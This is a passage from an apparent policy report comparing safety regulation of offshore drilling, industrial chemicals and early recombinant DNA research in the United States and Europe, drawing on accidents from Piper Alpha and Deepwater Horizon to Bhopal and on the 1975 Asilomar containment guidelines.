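In November 2003, ten years after the safety case rules took effect, a corroded gas line burst on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea. The day was windy and the gas did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law and paid a fine of about $290,000, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

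HSE then inspected about 100 installations and reported in 2007 that their main structures were in reasonable condition but that other parts, such as pipes and valves, were deteriorating. Some companies could not keep track of which safety equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. Paterson still defends the approach, arguing that no regulator could write detailed rules for such a complex industry and that HSE did find the deterioration. But HSE found it by sending inspectors to look at valves, so the episode seems to be better evidence for inspection than for safety cases.

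In 2005, HSE had also stopped requiring operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years, because each resubmission brought less benefit than the last. It required a thorough review at least every five years instead. Operators also had to describe how they had consulted their workers, and HSE discouraged them from leaving the risk assessment to consultants.

### Norway's duties and three-way cooperation

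Norway's worst offshore accident happened in March 1980, when a fatigue crack broke a leg off the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers. It capsized, and 123 people died. Over the next decade, Norway moved away from detailed state inspection and made companies responsible for checking themselves.

The Norwegian system resembles the British one, but the regulator does not formally accept a safety case. Operators must analyse their risks, set their own limits on acceptable risk and make sure their contractors follow the rules. They need the regulator's consent before important steps such as drilling an exploration well or running an old platform beyond its planned life. Norwegian officials have avoided approving the details because companies might then treat safety as the state's responsibility. Magne Ognedal, then head of the regulator, told the US commission that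 risk must be managed "at every level and in every company".

Norway also gives workers and unions a formal role. Workers elect safety delegates who can stop dangerous work, and unions meet regularly with companies and the regulator in a national Safety Forum. In the late 1990s the three groups disagreed about whether safety was getting worse, so the regulator started an annual study of risk across the industry, which combines data on leaks and other near misses with surveys of workers. The study seems to be Norway's most useful contribution, because it gives parties with opposing interests a common set of facts about the risk of future accidents.

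Norway has still had narrow escapes. In 2004 gas blew out of the seabed beneath the Snorre A platform, and the crew regained control of the well before the gas ignited. After reviewing the lessons of Deepwater Horizon, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (2014) concluded that the industry still needed to manage major-accident risk better and to separate the indicators for major accidents from those for personal injuries. Norway's Auditor General found in 2019 that the authority had been too slow to use its stronger powers when companies failed to correct violations. This matters because cooperation works less well if companies don't expect the regulator to use those powers.

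### The American rulebook and the Macondo well

American offshore rules in 2010 were mostly prescriptive. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, sent inspectors to rigs with a checklist of possible violations. The same agency leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from it.

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to temporarily abandon BP's Macondo well, in 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. Cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to hold back the oil and gas. A pressure test indicated that the cement was leaking, but the crew and BP's supervisors explained the result away. Gas reached the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well, failed to seal it. Eleven men died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

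MMS rules did not require that pressure test or specify how to interpret it. The National Academies also found that the industry and the government had trusted blowout preventers too much, despite many warnings that they could fail. Both problems fit the usual objection to prescriptive rules.

A safety case might not have saved the well either. Australia had also adopted safety cases after Piper Alpha, but in August 2009 the cement failed in a well at Montara, off its northern coast, and oil leaked for more than two months. The well itself was supervised by a different agency from the safety-case regulator, and an official inquiry found that agency's oversight badly inadequate.

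The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate, blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that political pressure for revenue and faster permits had weakened MMS. Until after the disaster, industry opposition had blocked a rule requiring safety management systems. It had also blocked wider incident reporting, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses. Bob Graham, who led the commission with William Reilly, said the conflict within MMS had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

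| Recommendation in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| An independent safety agency within the Interior Department | Interior created a separate safety bureau, but it reported to the same official as the leasing bureau |
| Safety cases for very deep and other high-risk wells | Not adopted; operators must have a safety management system |
| Public reporting of near misses | Interior set up a voluntary, confidential scheme |
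| An industry safety institute like the nuclear industry's | Companies created one inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group |

*The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) notes that the new management-system rule borrows many principles from the North Sea. Operators must identify hazards, control changes to equipment, train workers and hire auditors. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) judged the rule inadequate for preventing major accidents. It does not require operators to reduce risk to any particular level, and the regulator does not have to review their analysis of major hazards before dangerous work begins. The rule requires much of the paperwork of a safety case but gives no official the power to reject it. Audits also suggested that many companies were doing the minimum.

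Interior also strengthened the prescriptive rules with a 2016 rule on well control, which set new requirements for well design, cementing, monitoring and blowout preventers. The government expected the rule to cost $890 million over ten years. The spill cost BP about $65 billion, so the rule would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another such spill by 1.4 percentage points over the decade. An industry study estimated that the draft rule would cost about $32 billion, in which case it would have to cut the chance by almost 50 points to break even. Nobody thought the chance of such a spill was that high, so the dispute over the rule was about which cost estimate was right.

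### Where the American system stands in 2026

The first Trump administration relaxed the well control rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened it in 2023. In February 2026 the safety bureau proposed to relax it again, though modestly. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would no longer have to send the government their independent inspectors' qualifications unless it asked (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*). In August, Interior also proposed to loosen its Arctic exploration rules, including those on relief rigs, which stand ready to drill a second well if the first blows out (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The Arctic proposal could matter more, because help is so far away there.

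The largest change came in July 2026, when the Interior Department merged its offshore leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves the post-2010 safety regulations in force and keeps revenue collection in a separate office. Interior argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures rather than the way MMS was organised.

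That account leaves out part of what the National Commission found. The Commission traced the immediate causes to the companies, but it also concluded that MMS's mixture of duties had made the agency less effective and more open to outside pressure. Former investigators warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The administration had also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office.

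Still, the merger does not fully recreate MMS, and the split was never as complete as the commission wanted. Norway is also a partial counterexample, because until 2004 one directorate both managed oil resources and policed safety, and it had no disaster on the scale of the Kielland after 1980. A combined agency can apparently work if its leaders are willing to delay production for safety, though separation makes that easier. The staff cuts may matter at least as much as the merger.

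### What the accident data can show

A leak that ignites can destroy a platform, so leaks are the best available near-miss data, but the three countries define them differently. Britain collects reports of leaks of almost any size and grades them as minor, significant or major. Norway's main indicator counts only leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second. American operators report gas releases that shut down equipment. A leak of 0.05 kilograms per second that lasts ten minutes, releasing 30 kilograms of gas, could count as significant in Britain, would not appear in Norway's indicator, and would count in the United States only if it triggered a shutdown.

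Trends within a country are more reliable than comparisons between countries. Major and significant leaks in Britain fell from about 140 in 1999–2000 to 61 in 2008–09, then rose to 85 the next year. British oil and gas output fell by more than 40% over the decade, which may explain part of the improvement. Norway's count fell proportionally more, from more than 30 a year in the early 2000s to about ten in 2007. This drop followed the start of the joint risk study, but Norwegian companies also set themselves targets for leaks in those years. The United States has no comparable series.

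The US commission's full report found that from 2004 to 2009 the offshore industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. Yet the United States reported the fewest injuries among its international peers, which suggests that companies left many unreported.

The gap in death rates is large enough to take seriously, but differences other than safety cases may contribute to it. Wells in the Gulf of Mexico reach much deeper water than most in the North Sea, and economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute, estimated that each extra 100 feet of depth made a reported incident on an average Gulf platform 8.5% more likely. The Gulf also has hurricanes, more small operators and weaker unions. Helicopter crashes make the totals harder to compare, because a single crash can add many deaths, as when 16 people died off Scotland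 in 2009, and some statistics leave such deaths out.

Most offshore deaths come from falls, lifting accidents and other everyday hazards, which may have little to do with the risk of a blowout. A company can get much better at preventing minor injuries while its pipes corrode. Not long before the Macondo blowout, BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999.

Britain has had no disaster on Piper Alpha's scale since 1988, but this is weak evidence too. If the true rate under the old rules was one disaster per 3,000 platform-years and the reforms achieved nothing, a hundred platforms running from 1993 to 2026 would still have had about a one-in-three chance of a clean record. Britain also came close to a disaster in 2012, when gas leaked from the Elgin platform for seven weeks. A flare kept burning nearby for the first several days, but the wind carried the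 gas away from it.

### Paper safety and confirmation bias

The most damaging evidence against safety cases comes from the Royal Air Force. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified that danger but didn't.

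The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the disaster in 2009 and found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they saw their task as documenting its safety. The project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

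Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and discount the rest. She contrasts this with a good hazard analysis, which asks them to find ways the system could fail. A regulator who spends months reading the operator's argument may also start to think like the operator. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

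Other critics worry more about the oil companies' power than about psychology. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* called the British system essentially self-regulatory, because it leaves the hard decisions to oil companies. The sociologist Charles Woolfson argued that British companies used the language of goal-setting to resist any rule with a specific target, dismissing such rules as old-fashioned.

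Defenders of safety cases answer that these are failures of practice. Feakins and colleagues describe a proper safety case as a document that engineers develop from the start of a design and maintain until the system's retirement, and they regard "paper safety" as the result of doing this badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who run the equipment write them. This defence has some force, but its supporters can use it to explain away any disaster by blaming a badly written case.

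A better reply is that confirmation bias affects every kind of safety approval. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the company engineers who certify American aircraft on the government's behalf did not suffer badly from this bias. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, suggest that they do. Congressional investigators found that regulators had delegated much of the approval to Boeing's staff and failed to challenge the company's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a fault. So Ladkin was probably wrong about aviation but right that safety cases are not uniquely vulnerable.

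HSE has more power as a challenger than QinetiQ had on the Nimrod project, because QinetiQ was a contractor and HSE is a public authority that can stop a platform from operating. But nobody has measured how often HSE's challenges find dangers that operators missed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who take some of the criticisms seriously, point out that for most safety activities, it is still not known whether they work or are worth their cost.

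Leveson's preferred model is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE sets strict technical requirements, demands physical evidence that each critical part meets them, and uses frequent audits by people from outside the shipyard. The Navy lost 16 submarines in non-combat accidents in the half-century before SUBSAFE and has since lost none that the programme had certified, a better record than any offshore regulator's. But the programme covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and return to the surface, and the Navy can delay a submarine without losing revenue.

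## Chemicals: toxic substances and major plant accidents

Chemical plants can burn and explode like oil platforms, and governments use similar tools to prevent these accidents. Chemicals can also harm people slowly, when they take in small amounts for years from air, water and food or at work. Slow harm can affect millions of people, and doctors often cannot trace an illness to a particular substance. A plant disaster has an obvious cause but may happen only once in a generation. The United States and Europe have separate laws for the two problems, and a country can handle one well and the other badly.

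### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use to stay on the market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" remedy. To order tests, EPA first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which is hard to do without tests. Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the original chemicals and had restricted only five, including the industrial oils known as PCBs, which Congress had ordered it to restrict.

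The asbestos case showed how heavy EPA's burden of proof was. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, because EPA had not properly compared it with milder measures.

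The court's objection was reasonable for some products. Pipes, shingles and roof coatings accounted for about half the ban's cost but fewer than seven of the lives saved. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill about twice as many people. But few industrial hazards were supported by stronger evidence than asbestos. If EPA could not ban it, the agency had little hope of restricting a chemical whose dangers were still uncertain. EPA completed no other restriction on an existing chemical under this part of the law for 25 years.

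American asbestos use nevertheless fell by more than 99% from its peak in 1973, mostly without a ban. Workplace rules and lawsuits both helped. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, recalls that a 1973 ruling by the same Fifth Circuit began the modern era of asbestos litigation. Liability worked here because asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so victims could show what had made them ill, but it took decades, and a great many people died in the meantime.

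### The 2016 amendments

Congress dropped the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. The agency must also keep at least 20 existing chemicals under evaluation and take each high-priority one from selection to a final rule within seven years. Companies can no longer start making a new chemical just because 90 days have passed. EPA must first make a finding about its safety.

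EPA has missed many of its deadlines. In June 2026 it still had to propose rules for 14 chemicals that it had found to pose an unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). It finished evaluating one group of flame retardants in September 2020 and had a year to propose a rule, but was planning to do so six years later. EPA also had 571 submissions awaiting review, mostly for new chemicals. Delaying a new chemical does not always protect people, because it may be safer than the old one that stays on sale in the meantime.

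Court rulings in 2026 show that chemical regulation still depends heavily on judges. In May the Ninth Circuit found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision to leave some sources of a flame retardant unregulated. In September the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of workers, and the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule was based. The court held EPA to a stricter standard of evidence than most agencies face (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). An agency that expects to defend every finding against that standard will tend to pick chemicals with a long record of harm.

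In November the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to a narrower asbestos ban that EPA had adopted in 2024. Industry groups thought the ban went too far, while a union and health groups thought it did too little, but none had properly shown that the rule harmed it or its members. The court did not consider whether the ban itself was lawful (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The rule is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, though it does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

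Further changes could make it harder to restrict chemicals. EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, proposed in September 2025, would undo parts of the agency's 2024 evaluation rules. In January 2026 House Republicans held a hearing on a draft bill that would change the criteria for regulating new and existing chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might renew EPA's power to charge companies for reviews but would probably not make larger changes. A stopgap budget law had already extended that power in September.

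### How REACH works

Europe had the same problem with old chemicals. About 100,000 were on its market by 1981, and under a 1993 law officials selected only about 140 for a full evaluation. In 2006 the European Union replaced this system with REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals).

1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required at higher volumes. Without a registration it cannot sell the substance.
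2. The European Chemicals Agency checks some of the files for missing data, and national authorities investigate substances that look dangerous.
3. The agency lists "substances of very high concern", such as carcinogens and chemicals that build up in the body. The list has about 250 entries. Suppliers must tell business customers when a product contains more than a small amount of one.
4. The European Commission moves some of these substances to a shorter authorisation list. After a set date nobody may use them without permission. Applicants must show that they control the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.
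5. The Commission can also restrict or ban a substance for everyone. For this step, the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable.

REACH therefore moves only part of the burden of proof to companies. They must supply data to enter the market, but registering a substance does not mean it has been approved, and officials still have to make the case for a ban.

| | United States | European Union |
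|---|---|---|
| Data on existing chemicals | Fewer than 200 tested by EPA order by 2005 | More than 20,000 substances registered by 2018 |
| Restrictions | Five chemicals or groups under the original law; ten more from 2016 to mid-2026 | More than 70 entries, many from older laws |
| Recent pace | Five of the ten in 2024, one of which a court has struck down | 11 since 2022 and six in the final stages |

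The European figures for recent restrictions come from EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The counts are not strictly comparable, because one entry can cover a single use of one chemical or thousands of related substances. The gap in data is much larger than the gap in restriction counts and harder to discount.

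In the late 2010s, however, the European agency found important safety information missing from around 70% of the files it checked, although it deliberately chose files that looked weak. Imports are another gap. According to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), inspectors from 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Of the restricted substances they checked, 16% did not comply with the rules.

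In 2003 the Commission expected REACH to cost companies €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over its first decade or so and to bring health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years. The benefit figure assumed that REACH would prevent a tenth of all disease caused by chemicals, so it was more of an illustration than a forecast. The European agency later estimated that restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 would bring €2.1 billion a year in health benefits at a cost of €0.5 billion. These estimates are better evidence, but they are still predictions, and they come from the agency that runs the system. REACH has clearly produced more information than the American law did, but nobody has shown how much disease it has prevented.

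The Commission promised in 2020 to strengthen REACH. One idea was to add a safety margin for the combined effects of several chemicals (European Outdoor Group, *REACH revision not to be continued*). The Commission's internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025, and the Commission dropped the revision in April 2026 (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). It plans smaller technical changes instead, which it can make with a committee of national officials. The chemical industry welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it (Food Packaging Forum, *REACH reform suspended*).

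### PFAS

Both systems acted late on PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals that resist heat, water and grease. Companies use them in non-stick pans, firefighting foam, waterproof clothing and computer chips. Some PFAS barely break down in nature and stay in the human body for years, so a mistake is very hard to reverse.

The American company 3M began making PFAS in the late 1940s. In 1975 two university scientists found signs of them in ordinary people's blood and contacted 3M. In 1981 another manufacturer, DuPont, found one called PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers and a newborn baby. The 1976 Act required companies to report evidence of substantial risk immediately, but EPA did not receive this finding until a lawyer suing DuPont sent it in 2001. DuPont settled EPA's resulting case in 2005 for $16.5 million. Much of the best evidence on disease also came from a lawsuit,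 whose settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people near a DuPont plant in West Virginia. In 2012 the study's scientists found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney cancer.

Americans' exposure to PFOS and PFOA, the two best-known PFAS, fell well before strict rules existed. Under pressure from EPA, 3M agreed in 2000 to stop making PFOS, and eight companies agreed in 2006 to phase out PFOA by 2015. Between 1999 and 2018, average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% for PFOS and 70% for PFOA. This is unusually good evidence that cutting production reduces exposure, even for persistent substances. But companies replaced the two chemicals with other PFAS, one of which was found in North Carolina's drinking water.

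Europe restricted PFOS from 2008 and PFOA from 2020. REACH did not solve the problem earlier, partly because it exempts polymers, including many PFAS, from registration. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS as a group, with extra time for some uses. A group restriction would prevent companies from replacing one banned chemical with a close relative, but regulators would also have to decide about uses in medicine and electronics that have no good substitute. The European Chemicals Agency planned to finish its scientific evaluation by the end of 2026, after which the Commission and member states would decide.

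The United States adopted its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024. EPA has since said it will keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, but it wants to give water companies until 2031 to meet them and to drop the limits on several other PFAS. A federal court was due to hear a challenge to the 2024 rule in September 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The same court had already upheld EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances, a listing that makes it easier to recover clean-up costs from polluters. The legal test was whether they "may present substantial danger", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*. That wording lets an agency act on much less evidence than it would need to find an unreasonable risk.

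### How often alarms are false

Regulators acted too late on PFAS, but critics of precaution worry more about false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner looked for real examples of false alarms in a 2007 study. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in 2013 in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency.

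The researchers found 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They rejected cases where the risk was real, the science was still unsettled or no government had regulated the supposed hazard. They also excluded cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly or were really objecting to a new risk that the rule had created. Only four cases remained: the 1976 swine flu vaccinations in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

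This is useful evidence against the claim that history is full of false alarms, because many of the commonly cited examples are wrong or unproven. But four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate of precautionary regulation, since the researchers started from public controversies rather than a sample of rules and classified each case using their own judgement. Scientists can rarely prove that a substance is harmless, so a rule against a harmless chemical could stay in the "unsettled" group forever. The study also could not count useful products that companies never developed because they expected a ban.

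The result is also hard to apply to rare catastrophes, because a good policy against them should produce many false alarms. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster. It is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If a government acts on 50 such threats, each with a 2% chance of being real, about 49 will be false alarms. The government will spend $5 billion and prevent an average of $10 billion in damage. A very low rate of false alarms would suggest that it was waiting too long to act.

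Swine flu fits this description. After a soldier died in New Jersey in 1976, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Preparing the vaccine was probably right given what officials knew. Using it before the virus had spread is harder to defend, because they could have stockpiled it and waited. They at least stopped vaccinating within three months, whereas saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from the late 1970s until 2000.

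### From Flixborough to Bhopal

Plant safety rules on both sides of the Atlantic followed disasters. In June 1974 a temporary pipe burst at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. Workers had installed it without a proper engineering design to bypass a cracked reactor. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. It was a Saturday, and many more would have died on a working day.

Two years later a reaction overheated at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over nearby towns. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. The authorities did not know what was in the cloud, and the evacuation began 16 days after the accident. The first Seveso directive, adopted in 1982, therefore required companies to tell the authorities which dangerous substances they held and how they would prevent accidents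 and respond to them.

In December 1984 water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The refrigeration system was off, and the equipment that should have neutralised or burned the gas was out of service or inadequate. Thousands of people died within days. Like the cables at Browns Ferry, the layers of protection had seemed independent in the design, but at Bhopal the plant's managers had let them all deteriorate at the same time.

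Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia, and a leak of another chemical there in 1985 sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that gave communities the right to know which chemicals nearby plants stored and released. In 1990 Congress ordered both the workplace safety agency and EPA to write accident-prevention rules, and created the Chemical Safety Board, modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes.

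### Seveso and American plant rules compared

Europe revised the Seveso directive in 1996 and 2012. It now covers about 12,000 sites, close to the number under EPA's accident-prevention rule.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | Authorities examine reports from the most dangerous sites and must stop operations if safeguards are seriously deficient | Operators file a risk management plan with EPA but do not need its approval |
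| Land-use planning | Authorities must consider accidents when they approve new plants or building nearby | Left to states and local governments |
| Public information | Basic safety information for every site must be online | Communities can ask what plants store; access to worst-case scenarios is limited for security reasons |
| Investigation | National authorities investigate and report major accidents to a shared database | The Chemical Safety Board investigates but cannot order changes |

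Like an offshore safety case, the European safety report can miss dangers that the operator overlooks or dismisses. In September 2001 a store of rejected ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, killing 31 people. The plant's safety report did not consider an explosion in that building. In 2005 a fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, exploded after a tank overflowed, causing about £1 billion of damage. Nobody died, mainly because it was early on a Sunday. The operator had not treated an explosion of that kind as a credible danger.

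Land-use planning protects people even from accidents that a plant's safety report leaves out, because distance reduces harm whatever causes the explosion. At Toulouse, the city had grown up around the plant, and the blast injured thousands. France then passed a law in 2003 letting authorities buy out homes near existing plants. European planning rules mostly affect new building, so without such purchases they take decades to reduce the number of people at risk.

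Ammonium nitrate exploded in April 2013 at a fertiliser store in West, Texas. Fifteen people died, and the blast wrecked a nursing home, a school and an apartment building nearby. EPA's accident-prevention rule did not cover ammonium nitrate, so the owner's plan dealt only with ammonia. EPA tightened other parts of the rule in 2017, relaxed them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024, but did not add ammonium nitrate. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version.

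EPA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost about $260 million a year and that accidents at covered plants were causing about $540 million a year in damage. By those estimates, the rule would have to prevent nearly half of the damage to pay for itself. But EPA based its damage estimate on accidents from 2016 to 2020, when no American plant had a disaster like Bhopal. A disaster that cost $50 billion and had a one in 500 chance of happening each year would add $100 million a year to the expected damage.

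### Accident rates

European authorities report roughly 30 major accidents a year at about 12,000 sites, or one per 400 sites a year. American plants covered by EPA's rule had about 150 reportable accidents a year from 2004 to 2013 and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. The later figure equals one per 120 sites a year.

Most of that difference could come from definitions. An American plant must report an accident if a release of a listed chemical injures anyone. The European threshold is one death, six people on the site hospitalized for at least a day, or serious damage by some other measure. A leak that sends two workers to hospital overnight counts in the United States but usually not in Europe.

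Insurance losses are easier to compare. In 2013 Rafael Moure-Eraso, then chairman of the Chemical Safety Board, cited figures from the insurer Swiss Re that put losses at American refineries at about three times the European level. That is suggestive, but the underlying data are not public, and differences in the age and size of refineries could explain part of the gap. The American decline of about a third is also encouraging, but the rules changed little during that time, so better company practice or the closure of bad plants may explain it. We can't tell from any of these figures which system is better at preventing a disaster like Bhopal.

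### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board is the American feature that Europe most obviously lacks, although some European countries have similar bodies, including one that France created after a large chemical fire in Rouen in 2019. The board has just over 40 employees and no power to enforce its advice, but companies tend to follow it, as TribLive reports. Because the board neither writes nor enforces the rules, it can criticise regulators as well as companies. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the board found that BP had relied on low injury rates as a sign of safety while the equipment deteriorated. The industry then wrote new standards for tracking leaks and other warning signs, and for keeping temporary offices away from dangerous equipment.

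The White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board by October 2025, arguing that it duplicates the work of EPA and the workplace safety agency, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Both agencies can investigate accidents, but neither is well placed to report that its own rules or inspections failed. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, lobbied to keep the board, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports. Congress gave the board $14 million for the 2026 budget year in a bill that passed the Senate 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

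The president's next budget again proposed no money for the Chemical Safety Board, the sixth attempt to defund it since 2017 (OPB, 2026). In May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). The board was investigating the accident while its own future was in doubt.

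The board's budget is so small that it is probably worth funding even if it rarely prevents a disaster. The explosion at a Philadelphia refinery in 2019 caused an estimated $750 million of property damage, enough to fund the board for more than 50 years. In November 2026 the board warned again about the lack of valves that workers can close from a safe distance, which it linked to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations on such valves to EPA and the workplace safety agency had been open for more than two years by then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

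## Genetic engineering: laboratory research and crops

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. It had not harmed anyone, and no one could say what an accident would look like, so regulators knew even less about its risks than about those of reactors or chemical plants. The same methods were later used on crops, which the United States and Europe regulated very differently. Today the most serious worry is research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

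### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and Berg dropped the idea after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Others raised similar concerns at a conference in 1973, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee.

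In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that the committee had promised a conference to decide what came next.

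That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards, which should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

### Matching containment to hazard

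*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist |
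| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Air pressure that keeps germs inside, bacteria that grow poorly outside |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | Postponed |

The most original safeguard was biological. Scientists could breed bacteria that needed special nutrients and died outside the laboratory. The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976 required one class of these weakened bacteria to have a survival rate of no more than one in 100 million. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a spill of one millilitre would leave

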